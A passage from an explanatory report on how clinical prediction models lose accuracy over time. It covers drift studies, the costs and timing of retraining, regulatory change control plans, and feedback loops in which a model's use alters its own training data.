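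### Four tools that nobody changed

Most of these results come from running old records through a model, but Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system had met its acceptance criteria before launch, and nobody changed the models, their inputs, their cut-offs or their purpose during that time. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within a day, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in specialist clinics using laboratory results and patient records. System D uses CT and MR measurements to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

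| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, months 0–5 | AUROC, month 6 on | Slope at validation | Slope, months 0–5 | Slope, month 6 on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread out as widely as they should be. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that predictions tend to be too high. System A's intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from a single fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% in the later period had a real risk of about 8%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 70%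 had a real risk of about 56%.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than discrimination, and in Systems A and B it clearly did. In the first six months their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01. System D fits the pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same months while its slope was still within the margin of error of 1. It ended with the best calibration of the four and the largest loss of AUROC. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have been slow to notice the problem with System D.

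The AUROC alone doesn't determine sensitivity, but a standard simplification gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity falls with it. Suppose that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital moves the cut-off to keep specificity at 90%. Sensitivity is then 50.5% at an AUROC of 0.82 and 42.5% at 0.78. Under these assumptions, a drop of 0.04 in AUROC means that the model misses eight more of every hundred ill patients.

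Kopanitsa then looked for factors that moved with the calibration slope from month to month, and missing inputs had the most consistent link. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall in the slope of 0.42 standard deviations in System A and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other three systems. Late data had a similar link in Systems A, B and D but only a weak one in System C. The figures for changes in patient demographics were between 0.03 and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still in progress and fields that staff had not yet filled in.

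These are correlations from at most two dozen monthly readings per system, and all four systems are in one organisation, where the same staff habits and computer changes may affect them all. The ranking of causes could easily differ in another hospital. Still, the patients in this organisation could have stayed much the same while the predictions got worse, because the data reached the models later and with more gaps. This is a problem for analysts, who usually justify using an accuracy figure in a new setting or a later year by arguing that the patients are similar.

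The study has other limits as a source for economic models. Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous, so nobody can compare them with other versions of the same products, and measured no costs or health outcomes. The figures for each phase average everything from month 6 onward, so on their own they don't give a yearly rate of decline, although Kopanitsa also charts monthly estimates, which worsened gradually rather than in sudden steps. Kopanitsa left out systems that staff had retrained or adjusted often, so the four systems represent neglect rather than typical maintenance. Some of the measured decline may come from clinicians who acted on a warning and prevented the outcome that the system had predicted. Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates of decline as universal.

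### How common drift is

The most often quoted figure on ageing models comes from a 2022 study that used data mainly from outside medicine, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. Vela, Sharp and colleagues combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that quality got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date and compared its error with its error when new, repeating this 20,000 times.

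The datasets covered delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, the temperature and humidity in Basel, and waiting times at four outpatient clinics. None involved a diagnosis. The models predicted quantities, such as minutes of delay, whereas a screening tool sorts people into two groups. Share prices are also much less stable than tumours as something for a model to predict. The 91% includes every pair that got worse by any amount, and some declined only gradually. It was useful in 2022 as a sign that models can get worse over time even when the data contain no sudden break, but it isn't the probability that a given clinical tool will fail.

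In the 2022 work, a neural network began to fail on one dataset after a year of good predictions, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Drift therefore depends on the combination of model and data, and evidence that one product stays accurate is weak evidence that a competitor's will. Some models also declined abruptly after a long stable period, so accuracy in the first year does not guarantee accuracy in the third.

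Some clinical tools have held up well. The largest example is an AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy in southern India and had served more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had specialists grade random images drawn about once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023. The AI's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%, and its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was similar to that in earlier studies. This is good evidence that the tool still worked after years of use at 45 sites with three makes of camera, but weaker evidence that its accuracy stayed constant. The study pooled all the years, and its sample contained only 146 severe cases, about 32 a year, too few to reveal a slow decline. It also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed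 some of the hardest ones. Several of the researchers work for Google, which developed the tool.

The six German models of Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also kept their AUROC when trained on records up to 2017 or 2018 and tested on later years, up to 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. To see whether the shift would have led to worse decisions, the team counted correct alerts and subtracted a weighted number of false alarms. This score, which they also call net benefit although it is not in money, did not change significantly between years. So poor calibration does no harm if few patients are close to the cut-off, and an analyst should check how many are before treating a shift as a loss. However, the study used only past records, and most of the team work for Dedalus, a health software company.

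A study from Hong Kong also suggests that performance declines slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on patients from 2017. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that the performance of a warning system in live hospital use stayed stable through September 2025. The evaluation had ended in January, however, and the later result rests on an informal extension that adds only eight months.

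Image-based tools can also drift, even though a damaged retina looks much the same in 2023 as in 2019. System D, which relies on scans, lost more AUROC than the three systems that rely on patient records, and the mammography AI needed a new cut-off. Evidence on drift is also thin because so few researchers test for it. *From surveillance to intelligence* (Rabbani, El-Tanani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of models for antimicrobial resistance. Only 15 tested the model on a later period or in another place, and only 5 reported calibration. An analyst therefore usually has to try several rates of drift.

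### The example tool under drift

Suppose the example tool loses two points of sensitivity a year, from 80% in the first year to 72% in the fifth, while usual care stays at 70%. The rate is invented but not extreme. With the same two bell curves and a specificity of 90%, the eight-point loss corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.93 to 0.91. Three of Kopanitsa's four systems had a larger fall in AUROC within two years.

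| Year | Sensitivity | Extra cases | Value | Licence | Net benefit | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 100 | $1.0m | $0.4m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| 2 | 78% | 80 | $0.8m | $0.4m | $0.4m | $1.0m |
| 3 | 76% | 60 | $0.6m | $0.4m | $0.2m | $1.2m |
| 4 | 74% | 40 | $0.4m | $0.4m | $0 | $1.2m |
| 5 | 72% | 20 | $0.2m | $0.4m | −$0.2m | $1.0m |

The five-year net benefit is $1.0m instead of $3.0m. Sensitivity has fallen by a tenth, but the net benefit has fallen by two-thirds because the tool's value comes only from its initial ten-point advantage over usual care. By the fifth year it has lost eight of those points, while the licence still costs the same. In the fourth year, sensitivity reaches 74%, the switching value from the sensitivity analysis, and the tool only breaks even. In the fifth, it still finds 20 people whom usual care would miss, but finding them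 costs more than the payer is willing to spend.

For this tool, each percentage point of sensitivity lost per year takes $1.0m off the five-year total, so a loss of three points a year reduces it to zero. If the clinic kept the tool beyond five years while it lost two points a year, the tool would find no more cases than usual care in the sixth year and fewer in the seventh, by which time the running total would be back to zero.

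Retiring the tool after the third or fourth year leaves the clinic with $1.2m, which is $0.2m more than if it kept the tool for the fifth. The gain is small because the decline is slow. If the decline were three points a year, the clinic would end up with nothing after five years, but with $0.9m if it stopped after the third. These savings depend on the contract. If the clinic has paid for all five years in advance, stopping saves no money, and it should keep using the tool for as long as it finds any extra cases. A payer that expects drift therefore has a reason to prefer a licence it can cancel each year, even at a somewhat higher price.

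The timing of the loss matters as well as its size. If a new scanner caused the same eight-point loss all at once at the start of the second year, the tool would find 180 extra cases over five years instead of 300, and the net benefit would be −$0.2m. Stopping use of the tool at the end of the second year would give a net benefit of $0.4m.

The example tool could also lose specificity, which so far has matched that of usual care. A fall of three percentage points would produce 270 more false alarms a year. At $2,256 each, the figure in Ziegelmayer and colleagues' lung cancer study, these would cost about $609,000, slightly more than the tool's net benefit in the first year. At the London breast screening services, the AI's recall rate was at least seven percentage points above the first reader's before the team moved the cut-off.

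To retire a tool at the right time, the clinic has to know the tool's current sensitivity, which is hard to measure. Even if the clinic learned the true diagnosis of all 1,000 ill patients each year, chance alone would make the measured sensitivity vary by more than a point in either direction. A drop from 80% to 78% in one year would not stand out from this variation. A drop to 76% by the third year probably would, just in time for the break-even year. In practice, patients whom a test misses go home undiagnosed, and their illness is found later or never. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers missed at screening. With the same delay, the clinic would get its full count of the first year's missed cases only in the fifth year, when the example tool is already losing money.

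## Retraining and updating

The drift calculations left out any updates to the example tool. In practice, its owner can retrain it by refitting the model on newer data, or recalibrate it by adjusting only the predicted risks. Both cost money, so an evaluation has to count the cost of each update as well as the accuracy it restores.

### The steps of an update

An update starts when someone notices that the model's performance has declined. Confirmed diagnoses are the surest evidence but come late. Guan and colleagues describe faster methods that work without them, by checking whether the model's inputs or scores have changed. Some of these changes are harmless, so detecting one doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

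Staff then have to find the cause, because retraining does not fix every decline in performance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In the model's first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt within 30 days. In February 2021 the figure abruptly fell to one in 136, because the hospital had started to run the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was still one in 22. A team that saw only the overall figure might have paid for unnecessary retraining.

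The next step is to gather recent records or scans and label each with the correct diagnosis or outcome. If clinicians have acted on the model's warnings, these data no longer show what would have happened without it. The cost of labelling varies widely. Labels are free for a model that predicts hospital admission, because the hospital already records every admission, but for a screening tool, specialists may have to examine each image.

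Once the team has the data, it chooses between refitting the model and recalibrating it. Davis and colleagues note that refitting on recent patients discards what the old model had learned, can go wrong when there are few patients, and may do no better than recalibration. Guan and colleagues add that a model updated on new data can lose accuracy on rare conditions it used to handle well. Recalibration is cheaper and safer, but it does not change how the model ranks patients, so it can correct calibration but not discrimination.

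Recalibration would not fix the example tool's decline, because the tool loses sensitivity while its specificity stays the same, which means that it has become worse at ranking patients. The clinic could lower the cut-off in the fifth year to get back to 80% sensitivity, but this would cause more false alarms. With the two bell curves from the drift calculation, specificity would fall from 90% to about 85%, adding about 480 false alarms a year. At the lung cancer study's $2,256 each, they would cost $1.1m, while the 80 extra cases detected would be worth only $0.8m.

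The team then revalidates the new version on patients whose data it did not use for training. If the clinic wants to know the new model's sensitivity to within two percentage points either way, and the true figure is near 80%, it needs about 1,540 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, that means confirming whether about 15,400 people have the disease, or a year and a half of the clinic's screening. If a specialist's check cost $20 per person (an invented price), the test would cost about $310,000. Checking only a sample of the people whom the model clears would be cheaper but less precise.

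If the tool is a regulated medical device, the change may also need approval. IT staff then have to install the new version, and someone has to tell the users. Davis and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates, warns users that predictions may look different and asks them to report concerns. They think a bigger revision, or the return of a paused tool, needs more explanation than fits in a banner. Training costs grow with the number of users, so an hour's session costs little for one clinic but a lot for a national programme.

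In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a full refit took about five minutes on a server with four graphics processors. Computing is probably the cheapest step in retraining models of this kind. For a diagnostic tool, labelling and revalidation are likely to cost the most, followed closely by approval when each update needs its own application. Labelling and revalidation depend on specialists' time, which does not get cheaper as computers improve.

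### Approval in advance

Regulators have created a way to approve several updates at once, called a predetermined change control plan. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, describes how these plans work in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The manufacturer submits the plan with an application for the device or for a change to it. If the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

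A plan has three parts. The description of changes lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits. The change plan gives the test data, methods and pass mark for each change, and explains how the manufacturer will install it and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A change that misses its pass mark must not go live.

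Every change in the plan has to stay within the device's original purpose, so a plan could cover refitting a lung cancer model on newer scans but not extending it to another disease. A manufacturer that wants to revise the plan itself will probably need a new authorisation. The manufacturer can also specify in the plan whether a change will be global (the same at every site) or local (adapted to one hospital or patient). Local changes could help with drift at a single hospital, but some countries may not allow them, and some do not accept these plans at all.

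In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three components for AI-enabled devices and confirms that a modification described in an authorised plan needs no further submission.

In an economic model, a plan replaces part of the cost of each update with a single cost at the start, so it is worth more for a tool that needs many updates. IMDRF warns that a plan lengthens preparation, raises initial costs and can delay the launch, and suggests that manufacturers could instead submit it with their first change. A plan does not reduce the cost of labels or testing, because the manufacturer still has to show that every new version meets its pass mark.

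### Hospital updates and vendor updates

A hospital that has built its own model controls every step of an update, chooses its date and knows which version is running. It also pays the full cost, and Davis and colleagues doubt that smaller organisations have enough patients or data scientists to do this work. The rules for hospital-built models are unsettled. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

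The vendor usually decides when to update a purchased tool. Davis and colleagues report that licences may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain the model, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for anyone else to update it well. A hospital that detects drift can then complain, wait for the next release or switch the tool off. However, a vendor can spread the cost of retraining over its customers. If ten clinics like the example clinic shared a $300,000 retraining, each would pay $30,000. But under a fixed licence fee, the vendor bears the cost while the clinics and their patients get most of the benefit, so it has a reason to retrain less often than its customers would like.

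An unannounced update leaves a hospital using a version it has not tested, and its cut-off may no longer suit the new scores. Even a version that ranks patients better could do harm if its scores were generally lower and the hospital kept the old cut-off. If such an update reduced the example tool's sensitivity by six percentage points at the clinic's cut-off, the tool would only break even, and the clinic would lose $600,000 of net benefit for each year it failed to notice. IMDRF recommends notifying users of updates, with advance warning of major changes, and labelling the software with information about the version in use.

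General-purpose language models make this more pressing because their developers update them for many kinds of customer at once. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology examination questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That model is now several generations old, some of the changes may have been random variation, and a different answer can be a better one. Still, a hospital that had validated the first answers would have known less than it thought about the later ones. Regulation is still developing. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release.

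An evaluation of a purchased tool should state which version of the tool its accuracy figures describe. Analysts can estimate the value of a contract that guarantees notice of updates, and time to test them, from the losses it would prevent.

### When an update pays for itself

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a problem of minimising total cost. They divide time into periods. At the start of each one, the owner either keeps the current model or pays *c* to retrain it. The model then makes *N* predictions, and each mistake costs *e*. Over the whole horizon:

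Total cost = *eN* × (sum of the error rates in each period) + *c* × (number of retrainings)

Dividing by *eN* leaves a single number that governs the decision, the price ratio α = *c* / (*eN*). α is the cost of one retraining as a fraction of what the owner would lose in one period if every prediction were wrong. A retraining that lowers the error rate by α for one period exactly pays for itself.

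For the example tool, the mistakes that matter are missed cases. There are 1,000 ill patients a year and each miss costs $10,000, so *eN* is $10m. If a retraining costs $300,000, α is 0.03. The update pays for itself if it raises sensitivity by more than three points for one year, or by more than one and a half points for two years. A programme with ten times as many patients would have an α of 0.003 at the same price, and should retrain more often. (Regol and colleagues note that α is also high where an update needs extensive validation, which describes most of medicine.)

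They also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings, *T* − √(α/*L*), where *T* is the number of periods and *L* is the most that one period's fresher training data can change the error rate. The example tool has five yearly periods and an *L* of 0.02, because each year's delay adds two percentage points to the error rate. The limit is 5 − √1.5, or about 3.8, so the clinic should not retrain more than three times. The formula is only a rough guide. For a single period, the limit is below one however little retraining costs, even though an update that saves more than it costs within that period is worth making.

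Deciding when to retrain is hard because the owner doesn't yet know how fast either the old model or the new one will decline. Regol and colleagues forecast both with a simple regression fitted to the record of earlier models. They tested the method on seven datasets, none of them medical, covering subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. It had the lowest total cost on six. The electricity data show why the decision should depend on the price of retraining. With hindsight, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1 and never when α was 0.9. A common method that retrains whenever it detects a shift in the data retrained about once in both cases, because it ignores the price.

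Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reaches a similar rule from business forecasting, where the uncertainty is about whether anything has changed at all. Katz calls the cost of an unnecessary update the churn cost. It includes engineers' time, computing and the risk that the new version is worse. The bias cost is the loss from keeping a stale model until someone fixes it. Keeping the model has an expected cost equal to the probability of a shift times the bias cost, so the owner should retrain when

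P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

In Katz's example, an update costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining saves money if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This calculation assumes that an update costs the same whether or not there has been a shift, and that it removes the whole loss.

Suppose the example clinic suspects that a new scanner has reduced the tool's sensitivity by eight points, which would cost $800,000 a year. If the clinic will use the tool for one more year, a $300,000 retraining is worthwhile once the probability of a real loss exceeds 37.5%. If it will use the tool for four more years, the threshold falls to about 9%. The usual standard of statistical significance would be far too strict here, because patients would go undiagnosed while the clinic waited for near certainty. If the suspected loss is only two points and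 the tool has one year left, retraining would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain, because the loss would cost $200,000, less than the retraining.

Better retraining triggers do not always save much money. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on models that choose among options written in ordinary text. Their Bayesian retraining system avoided retraining when a change in the data had not harmed the model, but it cost about the same as recalibration alone, so their main hypothesis failed. When the change had harmed the model, rechecking the cut-off every period was more likely to keep accuracy at the promised level. These were not clinical models, but the result is a reason to estimate the cost of recalibration before that of retraining.

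### Two emergency departments

The paediatric admission study is the most detailed test of how often to retrain. The researchers used records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital from mid-2018 to mid-2024. They trained a model on the first year of data, then compared nine retraining schedules, and no retraining, over the next five years. The bed error is the average daily gap between predicted and actual admissions. The hospital admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department.

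| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The final gap was larger than the average gap. By 2024 the static model's bed error had risen to 10.6 and its AUROC had fallen to 0.799, compared with 1.8 and 0.838 for the model retrained weekly.

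Most of the benefit came from the first few updates. Retraining once a year instead of never reduced the daily error by 3.6 beds. Going from yearly to monthly reduced it by another 1.3, and going from monthly to weekly by 0.16, which was not distinguishable from chance. However, a model retrained every two years did slightly better than one retrained every year. Admissions changed most from early 2022, when Covid spread widely in Western Australia, so a schedule with an update soon after the change may have had an advantage, in which case the timing of updates can matter as much as their number.

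The second study, by Williams and colleagues, covers the general hospital in Western Australia described earlier, which treats both adults and children. Half-yearly retraining cut the average bed error from 7.42 to 4.02 and quarterly retraining cut it to 4.48, with AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.892. To isolate the effect of the extra updates, the team compared the quarters in which only the quarterly model had newer data with those in which both models had the same data. The difference was about a tenth of a bed and indistinguishable from zero. (The bed errors in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Williams and colleagues seem to have let days with too many predicted admissions offset days with too few.)

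Updating a model more often brings diminishing returns. If performance declines steadily, halving the time between updates halves the average loss, so each halving reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, while the number of updates doubles. Some error is also unrelated to the model's age. In the paediatric study, the weekly model did worst when the number of visits swung widely, and newer training data cannot prevent that.

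The general hospital's training method probably weakened its updates further. Williams and colleagues kept all the old data at each retraining, so the newest quarter's data made up about 12% of the training set at the first update and about 3% at the last. They acknowledge that this may under-represent recent changes, and the bed error of both retrained models rose over the six years. Guan and colleagues cite evidence that clinical models trained on older records predict less well than those trained on recent ones. More frequent updates might have helped if Williams and colleagues had dropped the oldest years.

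Neither study supports monthly retraining for diagnostic tools, which may need people to grade new images. For bed forecasts, hospitals learn within hours whether they have admitted a patient, and refitting the model takes minutes. Both studies are simulations on past records from the same Australian city, and they have three researchers in common. They show how retraining affects accuracy, but neither measured what a wrong bed forecast costs, which an economic evaluation also needs.

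### The example tool with retraining

Suppose each retraining takes effect at the start of a year and restores the example tool's sensitivity to 80%, and that it then falls again by two percentage points a year. The licence still costs $2.0m over five years. The table gives the best timing for each number of retrainings.

| Retrainings | New model starts in | Extra cases in five years | Net benefit at $300,000 each | Net benefit at $150,000 each |
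| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 300 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| 1 | Year 4 | 420 | $1.9m | $2.05m |
| 2 | Years 3 and 5 | 460 | $2.0m | $2.3m |
| 3 | Years 3, 4 and 5 | 480 | $1.9m | $2.35m |
| 4 | Years 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 500 | $1.8m | $2.4m |

If each retraining costs $300,000, the clinic should retrain twice, and if each costs $150,000, it should retrain every year. The first retraining finds 120 more cases and is worth up to $1.2m. The second finds 40 more and is worth up to $400,000, and the third and fourth each find 20 more and are worth up to $200,000 each. The exact price does not matter very much, because at $300,000 every schedule with at least one retraining comes within $0.2m of the best schedule, while never retraining leaves the clinic $1.0m worse off than the best.

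When a tool's performance declines steadily, the cheapest interval between retrainings is √(2*c*/*k*) years, where *c* is the cost of one retraining and *k* is the number of dollars by which the owner's annual loss grows for each year since the last retraining. For the example tool, *k* is $200,000, so the interval is about 1.7 years if retraining costs $300,000 and 1.2 years if it costs $150,000. Because of the square root, the cost of retraining has to fall by three-quarters before it makes sense to retrain twice as often.

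With four retrainings, the tool's sensitivity is 80% every year, as the static evaluation assumes, but its net benefit is $1.8m instead of $3.0m because keeping it there costs $1.2m. If the tool drifts, an analyst who holds accuracy constant and leaves out this cost is assuming that retraining is free.

The same table can be used to estimate the value of advance approval. If a change control plan halved the price of each update from $300,000 to $150,000, the clinic would retrain four times instead of twice, and the best net benefit over five years would rise from $2.0m to $2.4m. The plan would therefore be worth up to $0.4m.

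The assumption that retraining always works is optimistic. If one attempt in four failed its tests and had to be repeated, the average price of a successful update would be $400,000, and the second retraining would only break even. Old labels reduce the gains further. Suppose the newest confirmed diagnoses are a year old, so that each new model starts at 78%. Two retrainings then give $1.4m, while a single one in the fourth year gives $1.5m, so the clinic should retrain only once. The delay costs the clinic $0.5m, more than the price of a retraining, so it would gain from paying specialists to label recent scans quickly if they could do so for less than $0.5m.

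The five-year limit also undervalues late updates. If a model is retrained for the fifth year, the analysis counts only one year of benefit against the cost of retraining, although the model would still have a sensitivity of 78% in the sixth. If the clinic expects to keep using the tool, the analyst should extend the time horizon or include the value the last retraining would still have after year five.

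## Feedback between a model and its own data

Clinicians act on a tool's output, and their actions change what happens to patients and what goes into the records, so a clinic may not be able to collect the clean recent data that the retraining calculations assumed. In a feedback loop, using a model changes the care, outcomes or data by which people later judge or retrain it. Unlike drift with outside causes, such as a new scanner, this change would not happen without the model.

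### An alert that prevents what it predicts

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can lead to septic shock, in which blood pressure collapses. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Clinicians respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the records contain a high-risk patient who did well.

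This feedback can distort a model's measured accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. An alert covers 1,000 patients and flags 100. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would go into shock, so the alert's true sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its warnings are correct.

| Shocks that early treatment prevents in flagged patients | Shocks among the 100 flagged | Shocks among the other 900 | Sensitivity in the records | Warnings that look correct |
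| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 20 | 10 | 67% | 20% |
| Nine-tenths | 4 | 10 | 29% | 4% |

The alert picks out the same patients in every row. It only looks worse because the treatment works better.

Retraining on these records can harm patients. Suppose treatment prevents half the shocks and the hospital refits the model. Patients whose danger signs used to give them a predicted risk of 40% now get 20%. If the alert sounds only above 30%, it no longer sounds for these patients, so clinicians stop treating them early and 40% of them go into shock. The next refit raises the predicted risk back to 40%, and the one after that lowers it again, so every second version misses the patients who most need early treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this naive updating.

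Hospitals acted on warning signs long before they had AI, so even a first model can learn from outcomes that earlier treatment has changed. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) compares two predictors of death within 24 hours, using records from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of treatable bleeding, predicted death no better than chance, while age, which nobody can treat, did much better. The experiment was deliberately simple, and haemoglobin may be a weak predictor partly because many people live with anaemia for years. But a developer who chose inputs by how well they predict death in old records would favour signs of dangers that medicine cannot fix.

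A drop in accuracy isn't always a sign of success, though. Logan Ellis and colleagues also describe two randomised trials in which pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury changed what clinicians did but didn't improve patients' outcomes. In one of the trials, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. A vendor whose product is losing accuracy could say that effective treatment is the cause, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether that is true.

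### Forecasts that bring themselves about

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no evidence of this because no such patient received ECMO.

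Doctors' own forecasts can have the same effect. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed those deaths and thought that 913 of the patients (64%) had had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, and nobody can check the experts' opinions. By contrast, *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* found no unexpected late recovery among patients whose hospital continued care despite a poor prognosis and followed them long term. This is reassuring about that hospital's careful protocol, which usually included at least seven days of observation, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals that decide sooner.

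Monitoring a model's accuracy may not reveal the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people. The centre uses a model to choose the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit.

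Suppose each group has 100 patients, and that with treatment 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. If treatment stops for the fast group, only 20 of its patients survive. Twenty more people die, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC after launch means harm.

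| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good forecast treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good forecast treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

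The radiotherapy case is in the first row and the sepsis alert is in the last. The table holds only when the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals seldom meet those conditions, but the table still shows that a stable or rising AUROC does not guarantee safety.

### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem the name performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, z for one patient's data, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction on that patient. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss over a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model in use,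 so it is written D(θ), and the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over patients drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters, θ, changes both its predictions and the patients' outcomes. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces, and the performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk.

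Neither property guarantees good care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The patient gets treatment in proportion to the predicted risk. If a prediction of 50% brings full treatment, a prediction of *p* leads to a real risk of 0.5 − 0.8*p*. The first model predicts 50%, the patient gets full treatment, and the observed risk is 10%. Successive refits predict 10%, 42%, 16%, 37% and 20%, and settle at about 28%.

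At that point the prediction is accurate and stable, but the patient gets only 56% of the full treatment and has a 28% risk instead of 10%. If the loss is squared error, the performatively optimal prediction is about 35%, which leads to a real risk of 22%. This prediction is too high by design, and the patient is better off for it. To get the risk down to 10%, the model has to keep predicting 50%, the risk without treatment, and so appear wrong by 40 percentage points. In a related result, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for decisions because it has changed nothing.

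### The 2023 simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these effects in 2023. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to simulate the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results.

| Simulated use | Result |
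| --- | --- |
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

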